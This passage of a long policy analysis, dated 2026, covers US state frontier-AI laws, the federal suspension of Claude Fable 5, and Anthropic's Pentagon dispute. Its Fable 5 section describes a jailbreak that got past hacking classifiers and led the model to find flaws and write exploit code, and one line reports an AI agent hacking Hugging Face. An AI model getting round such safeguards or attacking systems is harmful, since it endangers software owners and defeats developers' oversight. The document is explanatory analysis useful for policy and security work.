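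OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It said the framework requires these safeguards only when a model combines High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the system card. OpenAI had concluded from its tests and its internal Safety Advisory Group's assessment that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked such autonomy.

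Critics disputed both parts of this reply. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, because one of its earlier, weaker models had topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI has acknowledged that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on substitute tests.

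The timing of the clarification is the weakest part of OpenAI's case. If the autonomy condition was always part of the framework, OpenAI could have clarified the wording before it had a model that depended on that condition. If the condition was new, OpenAI had materially changed its framework, and SB 53 would have required it to publish the modified version and a justification within 30 days. Good faith might not help OpenAI either, because SB 53 excuses false statements that were reasonable and made in good faith but has no such exception for failing to follow a framework.

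The Attorney General's office told Nolan on 10 February that it couldn't comment, even to confirm or deny an investigation. No official had ruled on the allegation by then.

A ruling would affect how developers write frameworks for other models too. SB 53 doesn't specify how courts should interpret an ambiguous framework. A court could interpret it in the company's favor, which would reward vague drafting, or against the company that wrote it, as courts often do with contracts, which would give developers a strong reason to write clearly.

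OpenAI's caution may also have increased its legal exposure. If it had waited for definitive evidence before classifying the model as High, the Midas Project would have had a much weaker argument. Regulators should want developers to apply their thresholds early when the evidence is uncertain, so it would be unfortunate if other developers concluded from this dispute that they should wait.

### New York removes its limit on release

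New York's Legislature had tried to go further than California. Its original Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act would have prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical ...". The Act defined critical harm as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, from certain kinds of model conduct. The standard was open-ended, much like the one in negligence law, but the state could have enforced it before anyone was hurt.

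Under that rule, a company with a lax threshold could have followed its own policy and still broken the law, because the state would have had the final say on how much risk was reasonable.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original version of New York's bill in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. She objected in her memorandum that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), she first proposed replacing the bill's text with a nearly word-for-word copy of SB 53, and legislators then negotiated some stronger measures back in.

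The final version, which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, has no limit on release. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms that the amendments removed the prohibition and the yearly independent audit. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The Act now uses California's definition of catastrophic risk and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

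New York is still stricter than California in a few ways. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles its thresholds and the other required subjects. That wording could matter because it gives the Attorney General a basis for rejecting an overly vague framework. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and a large developer must file a disclosure statement about its ownership and contacts before it can operate a frontier model in the state.

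A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the Act and can write rules to implement it. Those rules could specify how much detail a framework needs or require more reporting, but they probably couldn't set a maximum level of risk, because legislators removed the only provision that would have supported one.

### Illinois adds an auditor

Illinois has adopted the audit requirement that New York dropped. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. It requires large developers to hire an independent third party every year to check their compliance. Latham & Watkins notes that California and New York have no equivalent requirement. The Act takes effect in January 2027, but the framework and audit duties start a year later.

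The engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, would require the auditor to have technical expertise in frontier model safety and no financial interest in the developer. The auditor's fee couldn't depend on its findings. The auditor would see unredacted documents, then report any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. The developer would publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

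This would address the detection problem in California. An auditor at OpenAI in February 2026 could have compared the framework with the safeguards on GPT-5.3-Codex and asked to see the autonomy tests, while the Midas Project had to rely on public documents. But an annual audit may come months after a release, so it's more likely to find a breach than to prevent one.

The auditor checks the company against "their own standards", as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) puts it. If a framework allows a 1-in-100 chance of disaster and the company stays below that level, the audit report should be favourable. The audit may still discourage vagueness somewhat. An auditor can hardly certify that safeguards were "appropriate" without asking what the company meant, and if it finds a material deviation, its report must include any recommendations for improvement.

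### California's new rules for auditors

On 9 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two bills on AI auditing, neither of which requires developers to be audited. SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set up, by January 2028, a system for designating "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called these organizations "super-auditors", able to assess whether a system goes beyond the legal minimum. According to CIO Dive, AB 1405 creates a state registry for AI auditors, with standards for independence, transparency and integrity.

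GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the enacted text of SB 813, which doesn't require a developer to have a model audited before releasing it. A company also doesn't become liable merely by failing to meet a standard identified under the law. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit carried out to such a standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer that passes can show the result to a jury, but the plaintiff can still argue that the developer took too much risk.

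The two laws leave SB 53's thresholds unchanged, but SB 813 may eventually make them easier to judge. Designated organisations must describe their metrics and methods in their applications and summarise them in yearly reports. If several used the same test for biological risk, a company whose framework left it out would have to explain why. SB 53 already requires frameworks to describe how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices", and a shared test would give California a better idea of what those are.

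### Complying in three states

The three states use the same compute threshold, revenue threshold and definition of catastrophic risk. Their main differences concern timing, audits and penalties.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework required from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Maximum acceptable risk | None | None | None |
| Deadline for most incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
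| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

A developer can handle most of this by writing one framework that meets the strictest version of each rule. It would describe its thresholds in the detail that New York requires, keep records that an Illinois auditor can check, and report to all three states within 72 hours of learning of facts that suggest a critical safety incident. Cooley considers this approach feasible.

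Even if a company publishes a single framework, three state attorneys general will interpret it. From 2028, a company that breaks one commitment could face up to $3 million in penalties the first time and up to $7 million if it does so again. Ambiguous wording is a larger problem than the penalties, because officials in one state may accept the company's reading while those in another reject it. A developer should therefore settle what its thresholds mean before a release depends on them. OpenAI would have benefited from doing this.

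Few large developers could avoid these laws by leaving the three states. Illinois lawmakers estimate that the states make up roughly 40% of the US AI market, according to Dougherty (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the laws as a de facto national standard, since developers will offer their most advanced models both in those states and everywhere else.

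### Federal preemption and federal standards

Congress could preempt the state laws, as the White House was urging it to do in March 2026. President Trump had signed an executive order in December 2025 directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state law. Cooley advised developers that the state laws remain in force until Congress or the courts act. In September, the office of Jerry McNerney, the state senator behind SB 813, was still justifying new California legislation by saying that the federal government was "unable or unwilling" to assess AI's risks (Sen. Jerry McNerney's office).

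SB 53 already makes several exceptions for the federal government. It doesn't apply where federal law preempts it, or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. If a defence contract forbade a company to disclose a model's existence, for instance, the company wouldn't have to publish a transparency report on that model. The definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful activity by the federal government.

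The states can also choose to defer to federal standards. California and New York can each designate federal incident-reporting rules that are at least as strict as their own, and developers can then follow those instead. New York also requires copies of the federal reports. Under the engrossed Illinois bill, a developer can satisfy the whole Act by following a designated federal standard, but only if that standard requires equivalent independent audits.

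A designated standard can be a law, a regulation, or a guidance document. A developer that chooses to rely on designated guidance and then fails to follow it violates the state's law, so a voluntary federal document could become binding on a company that opted into it.

The effect on developers would depend heavily on what Congress put in place of the state laws. A federal bill with its own limit, such as the one Anthropic has drafted, could give all developers the same maximum to design for. If Congress preempted the state laws without setting any standard, companies could keep their published thresholds, but states could not fine them under these laws for ignoring those thresholds.

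## The Claude Fable 5 suspension: a government stricter than the developer

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it shut off both models for everyone. Researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards against hacking. Anthropic considered this risk tolerable, but federal officials did not. The government had published no threshold that Anthropic could have checked before the release.

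### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model, which can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work. Fable 5 was for the general public, so Anthropic gave it the strongest safeguards it had ever used. These include classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking.

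Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Amazon notified Anthropic, but Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the finding to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else, as Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI*. The officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who spoke to him the same day.

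The next day, the government told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source at the company who said that Anthropic was given 90 minutes to take both models down in a call at 1 p.m., with no details of the threat. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access, in the United States or abroad, and made no exception for Anthropic's own staff. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

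Anthropic sent engineers to Washington that weekend. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5 (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Anthropic then restored Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure, but Fable 5 stayed offline. Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day.

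### The two thresholds

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that perfect resistance to jailbreaks was probably beyond any developer. It aimed to make any jailbreak of Fable 5 either narrow, so that it unlocked only a specific behaviour, or very expensive to find. It also monitored for misuse and kept customer data for 30 days so that it could investigate. Anthropic calls this combination "defense in depth". It was much more worried about a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities, than about a narrow one, and no tester had found a universal jailbreak.

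Officials wanted a known bypass closed before the public used the model any further. One told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration, to ensure national security agencies had strengthened their defences enough. Because other companies' models fell short of Mythos, the official didn't regard them as national security threats.

| | Anthropic | Federal officials |
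|---|---|---|
| Main question | What did this bypass let an attacker do that other models don't? | Could the public get at Mythos's hacking abilities? |
| Response to a narrow bypass | Keep the model available and improve the safeguards | Fix it or withdraw the model |
| Stated before release | In general terms | No |
| Maximum acceptable probability of harm | None published | None published |

Anthropic judged Fable 5's marginal risk against models already on the market, and argued that its safeguards made the risks comparable. Officials seem to have treated the bypass as a warning about the safeguards, regardless of what the model had produced in this instance. If one method got past the classifiers, another might get further, and the underlying model was far more capable than its competitors.

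The two sides might have accepted the same level of risk. Suppose both would tolerate a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance that Fable 5 enabled a major cyberattack, and both thought that full public access to its hacking abilities would create a 1-in-100 chance. If Anthropic put the odds that someone could extend the jailbreak to full access at 1 in 200, the risk would be 1 in 20,000, within the limit. If officials put those odds at 1 in 20, the risk would be 1 in 2,000, five times the limit. Neither side published such estimates, so outsiders can't tell whether they disagreed about how large the risk was or how much risk to accept.

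### Conflicting accounts

According to Tom's Hardware, White House adviser David Sacks wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or pull the model, and that the administration had imposed the controls "reluctantly". A source familiar with the government's thinking complained to Axios of a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic and said that fixing the problem or pausing access would have prevented the order. But a source close to the company said in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that Anthropic had received no details and had never refused to fix anything.

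These accounts are partly compatible. Digital Today reports that Amodei told senior officials the bypass was limited and not a serious threat, and that he maintained this after Bessent warned him he was making the wrong decision. Someone who declines to withdraw a model before seeing the evidence may think they are making a reasonable request for information, while the officials on the call hear a refusal.

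The technical dispute was about what the jailbreak had exposed. Anthropic tested eight other models, including some of its own older ones, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found that all of them could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the flaw. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any defender would ask. She thought the government's response was "way out of line" with the findings.

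Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter calling on the government to reverse the order. Nearly 150 security leaders had signed by 16 June, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). SC Media reports that the signatories described Mythos-class models as "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. They also objected that defenders use the same abilities to find and fix flaws. If a model helps defenders more than attackers, withdrawing it may increase the total risk from cyberattacks even though it reduces the risk from that model.

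Digital Today reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) also reviewed Amazon's findings before the order and that the administration judged the evidence sufficient. The NSA's review is not public, and outsiders know what Anthropic found only because Anthropic chose to publish it. The public evidence favors Anthropic's claim that this particular jailbreak added little, but it is less informative about whether someone could have extended the jailbreak.

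Officials may also have had reasons unrelated to the jailbreak. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* (2026) attributes the order to suspicions that a group linked to China had accessed Mythos 5. Herrera and Nolan describe an earlier disagreement over a South Korean telecoms company that was on Anthropic's list of trusted organisations and that officials suspected of Chinese ties. The administration was already fighting Anthropic over the Pentagon's decision to label the developer a supply chain risk. If officials' real concern was who had access to Mythos 5, a better classifier on Fable 5 would not have addressed it.

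The blogger thezvi criticized the order but saw a case for the government's power to issue it. In *The Once And Future Fable #2*, thezvi warned against assuming that the company will be right next time, because one day a developer will insist that a dangerous model is fine and be badly wrong.

### The legal basis

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a confidential notice to a particular company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly about semiconductors bound for China, but that this one was unprecedented in breadth.

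The letter cited two powers. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, Commerce can impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Under section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, it can require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown, a law firm, thinks the models' reported abilities give the concern about military intelligence some factual basis. But it found no precedent for using that concern to restrict every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose.

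It is also unclear whether using a model over the internet involves an export. The regulations treat the release of technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Fable 5 users get answers to their questions but don't receive the model's weights or code. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce said that remote access to cloud software isn't an export. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors think Commerce lacks that power now.

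Commerce could reply that access allows distillation, which means training another model on a model's answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the argument weak because the rules on deemed exports exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program. They do so even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from it.

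Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to overturn it. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the court may never have to decide whether Commerce had the power to impose them.

### No published standard

Neither of the cited powers specifies what an AI model must be able to do, or how easily users must be able to bypass its safeguards, before Commerce will step in, so Anthropic could not have found the threshold it crossed by reading the law. On 18 June, two House Democrats and two House Republicans asked Lutnick which "standards, criteria, and evidentiary thresholds" he had applied. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they also asked whether Commerce had evaluated all models against the same standard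 and what Anthropic would have to do to get the restriction removed.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, gave a partial answer at a House hearing in July. He said the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" and that such letters didn't need the interagency review that licences go through, according to S&P Global (2026). A developer reading his testimony would still not know how much risk was too much.

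Anthropic didn't object to the government having the power to block a model. In a June essay, Amodei had called for that power over models that third-party assessments found to pose unacceptable risks, along with protections against political favouritism. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, contrasted this proposal with what Amodei got, a "standardless export letter based on contested technical facts".

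If officials believed hackers might soon use the flaw, they could justify issuing a temporary order without waiting for Congress or setting a detailed standard. But urgency doesn't explain why Commerce lifted the order 18 days later, after weeks of technical work with Anthropic, without publishing the standard the model had met.

### What Anthropic changed and promised

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, and tells the user.

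A block rate of 99% wouldn't by itself stop a persistent attacker. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic says the few answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. Repeated attempts also give its monitoring more chances to detect the attacker.

Anthropic needed more than one attempt to satisfy the government. *How the world's top AI models were revived* (Axios, 2026) cites a US official who said that the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, found Anthropic's first changes inadequate. Anthropic reports that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Both statements can be true if CAISI thought the original safeguards were good in general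 but still wanted this gap closed. During the talks, the press reported that officials were insisting on guardrails that nobody could bypass. The officials evidently accepted less, but they haven't said how hard to bypass the guardrails had to be.

In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick recorded Anthropic's promises to detect and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Anthropic separately offered to:

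- give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards
- tell them quickly about significant jailbreaks
- dedicate staff and computing power to joint research
- help develop a voluntary security standard for the industry.

Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its promises. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that the letter contains no criteria for doing so and guarantees no notice, hearing or appeal. Anthropic therefore has a list of obligations but still no set level of risk to stay below.

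### A scale for rating jailbreaks

Anthropic argued that developers and governments need a common way to describe how bad a jailbreak is. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, it began drafting a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. The levels in Anthropic's early draft run from CJS-0, for findings that are merely informational, through low, medium and high to CJS-4, for critical ones. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. An assessor scores four dimensions:

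| Dimension | Scores low if | Scores high if |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | It significantly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work | It is already public |

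The sum of the four scores determines a provisional level. The assessor can raise that level, for example if the developer has no quick fix or if an attacker could combine the jailbreak with another one, but cannot lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the assessor stops there and rates the jailbreak CJS-0, however easy it is to use.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been severe. The same jailbreak today would score CJS-0 because every scanner detects the flaw, so attackers would gain nothing from it.

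Based on Anthropic's test results, the Amazon jailbreak would also seem to rate CJS-0, since other models could do the same. The scale therefore reflects Anthropic's position that a bypass matters only for what it adds to what other models can already do. An official who saw the bypass as a sign of weak safeguards could accept every score and still want the model withdrawn.

The baseline also moves whenever a competitor releases a stronger model. Once one widely available model can carry out a kind of attack, a jailbreak that unlocks the same ability in another model adds nothing on this scale. California's legislators avoided this problem in SB 53 by excluding other foundation models from the baseline for catastrophic risk.

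The draft helps developers decide which jailbreaks to fix first, but it doesn't set a risk threshold at which a developer must withdraw a model. For the most severe class, Anthropic promises to begin preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms the severity. Officials and developers could agree on a response to each level, such as a fix within a week for CJS-2 and restricted access within hours for CJS-4. They would also need someone other than the developer to check the scores, since a company can avoid a costly shutdown by rating a jailbreak one level lower.

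### Executive Order 14409 and its classified threshold

The government had started work on a threshold ten days before it acted against Anthropic. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for testing the hacking abilities of AI models and to determine the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes that determination after consulting other officials.

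The same agencies had to design a voluntary arrangement with developers. A developer can ask whether a model still in development counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners.

This is a capability threshold, but like the EU's compute threshold, it only determines which models get closer attention. A developer could learn that its model is covered, hand it over for 30 days and still not know which findings would lead officials to object.

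Trump's order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, but only in the sense that nothing in that section authorises one. The disclaimer does not limit Commerce's export powers. Kessler linked those powers to the order at the July hearing, saying companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the order's voluntary path. Someone familiar with the Anthropic case had already described it to Axios as a "de-facto licensing regime".

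The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies different weaknesses. Developers may decline to take part, the criteria may cover too few models, and 30 days may be too short to find the risks. The order also provides no new money, although the testing requires scarce specialists.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI was the next developer to face a federal request. It had shown the government what its forthcoming GPT-5.6 could do, and on 26 June it announced that it would first release the model only to a small group of vetted partners, as the government had requested. OpenAI said it didn't think such a process "should become the long-term default" (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, didn't object to extensive safety testing but wrote that he didn't like "the government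 picking the customers" (CNA, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). In early July, the wider release was still on hold while OpenAI met daily with officials for technical talks.

A limited release is much less disruptive than a recall, because no customers have built their products on the model yet. It also gives defenders time to find and fix flaws before attackers get the same tool. But OpenAI agreed to the request two weeks after Commerce forced a competitor's models offline, so it is hard to regard the limit as fully voluntary. A source told Axios that OpenAI had no insight into Anthropic's talks with the White House, so it couldn't use the terms of that settlement as a guide.

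GPT-5.6 Sol also powered the OpenAI agent that hacked Hugging Face in July, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). Two members of Congress, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, responded with an AI Kill Switch Act. Lieu had also signed the June letter asking what standard Commerce had applied to Anthropic. A statute could settle whether the government has the power to shut down a model, but developers would still need to know when it would do so.

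### The White House Accord

In September, the administration turned to a voluntary agreement that covers more than hacking. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that Trump and the heads of six technology companies had signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company.

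In June, Anthropic and the government disagreed about what the jailbreak exposed. An external auditor trusted by both could have repeated the tests within days. But the Cato Institute found that the recent US agreements lack a shared threshold, and without one, an auditor could confirm Anthropic's test results but not settle whether the model should stay on the market.

### Aligning with a threshold the developer can't see

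A developer can start by asking the government to assess its model under the executive order, but it shouldn't treat a lack of objection as approval. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified officials several times of the planned release and that they did not object. The government had also helped test Fable 5's safeguards. A developer in that position should ask for a written record of what officials tested and which discoveries after release would make them want the model withdrawn. Officials may refuse to commit themselves, but the request would at least show the developer which questions remain open.

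If, as the few public statements suggest, any model at or above Mythos's level has to go through the administration, a developer can compare its own model with Mythos on hacking tests. Its tests will differ from the classified ones, so a developer whose model comes within a few percentage points of Mythos should leave time for a government review before launch.

Preparation can also reduce the harm from a wrong guess. Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 from all users because it couldn't verify their nationality in real time. A developer that already verified its customers' identities could have cut off only those the order covered, though many users would object to handing over their documents. A developer could also build a control that sends all security-related requests to a weaker model during a jailbreak investigation, which would let it offer officials a partial pause within 90 minutes.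 Officials might accept this before issuing a formal order, but probably not afterwards, because an order like Lutnick's restricts access to the whole model.

Developers still can't tell from this how much risk the government will accept, and only the government can fix that. It has a good reason to keep its test questions secret, because developers could otherwise train their models to do well on them, but that is a weaker reason for hiding the threshold. The NSA could keep the test classified and publish the kind of harm and level of ability that concern it, and how resistant safeguards need to be. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could do something similar through its list of controlled technologies, which has a holding category for new items, so that every developer would know what concerns the government. Officials could share details that have to stay secret with developers' employees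 who hold security clearances, and the executive order already allows agencies to share their assessments with developers "as appropriate".

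## Anthropic and the Pentagon: a developer stricter than the government

In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. The department wanted a contract that allowed every lawful use. When Anthropic would not agree, the department designated it a supply chain risk, a label normally reserved for firms tied to foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued, and two federal courts reached opposite results under different statutes. The dispute over these limits came three months before officials found Anthropic too lax over Fable 5.

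### What the terms excluded

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under looser terms than ordinary customers. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that Anthropic's terms let the department use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but had always excluded the two disputed uses. But Anthropic couldn't see the department's prompts or block a prohibited use.

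In autumn 2025, the two sides discussed putting Claude on the department's GenAI.mil platform. Officials told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept a clause permitting use "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered his staff to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services.

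Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei replied publicly that these threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other treated it as essential.

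Both sides said they were not trying to take over the other's job. Anthropic accepted that the department makes military decisions, but thought a developer should decide which uses its product is fit for. Hegseth thought the law already set the limits on military action, and accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". According to WFMD, a local radio station, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, the dispute was mainly about who would have the final say.

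One of Anthropic's offers may have made this worse. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, claimed that Anthropic had demanded an "approval role" in operations. He cited a December meeting at which, by his account, Anthropic said the department could call in real time to ask for an exception to a restriction. Even if Anthropic saw this offer as flexibility, a commander in the middle of an operation could reasonably see it as a veto.

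### How far this was a risk threshold

The reasons Anthropic gave for the two exclusions differ in whether a better model would remove the objection.

In his *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" but that today's frontier models were "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He offered to work with the department on reliability, but said it had not accepted. He also wanted oversight and guardrails that don't yet exist. In a January email to the department, he had said that Anthropic based its proposals on its knowledge of how the models behave and fail, and was not second-guessing the department's expertise in running operations.

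This is the reasoning behind a risk threshold, but Anthropic published no figure. Suppose it would accept a model that mistook a civilian for a fighter in 1 of 10,000 decisions, and its tests showed a rate of 1 in 500. The model would then be expected to make four such mistakes in 2,000 decisions instead of 0.2, and its error rate would have to fall to a twentieth before Anthropic lifted the restriction. If Anthropic had published a figure like this, the department could have run its own tests and disputed the result instead of having to take Anthropic's word about when the model would be ready.

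Anthropic's objection to mass domestic surveillance was mainly moral, so a better model would not remove most of it. Amodei called such surveillance "incompatible with democratic values". The government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and he worried that AI could combine these into a picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a huge scale. A model that matched records to the right person 99% of the time instead of 90% would make fewer mistakes, but it would also be a more powerful tool for such surveillance. Anthropic did raise one concern about reliability, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. But Amodei's complaint that the law "has not yet caught up" suggests that new legislation would do more to change his mind than new test results.

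Anthropic had moral reasons for the weapons exclusion as well as concerns about error rates. It told the court that dropping either limit would contradict its "deeply held values".

### The designation and the two lawsuits

On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments that relied on it. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

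Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received the letter the next day. The designation was much narrower than his post. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei said it applied only to customers' use of Claude as a direct part of their contracts with the department. But Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

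The department had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic filed two suits on 9 March, one in San Francisco and one in the D.C. Circuit appeals court in Washington. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March that blocked Trump's ban, Hegseth's announcement and one of the designations. She found no support in the statute for the "Orwellian notion" that officials could brand an American company a potential adversary (quoted in SiliconANGLE, *Appeals court rejects Anthropic’s bid to block Pentagon blacklisting*, 2026). The government appealed on 2 April.

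On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. This didn't overturn Lin's injunction, which concerned a different statute. The judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military procurement during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They thought Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, so they agreed to hear the case quickly (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026)).

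| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | District court, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, Washington |
| Early ruling | Designation blocked, 26 March | Designation left in force, 8 April |
| Main ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful, 25 September, by 2–1 |
| Position in early December 2026 | Permanent injunction | In force |

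On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. The court had apparently announced no decision on the request by early December.

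### Whether a government may penalise stricter limits

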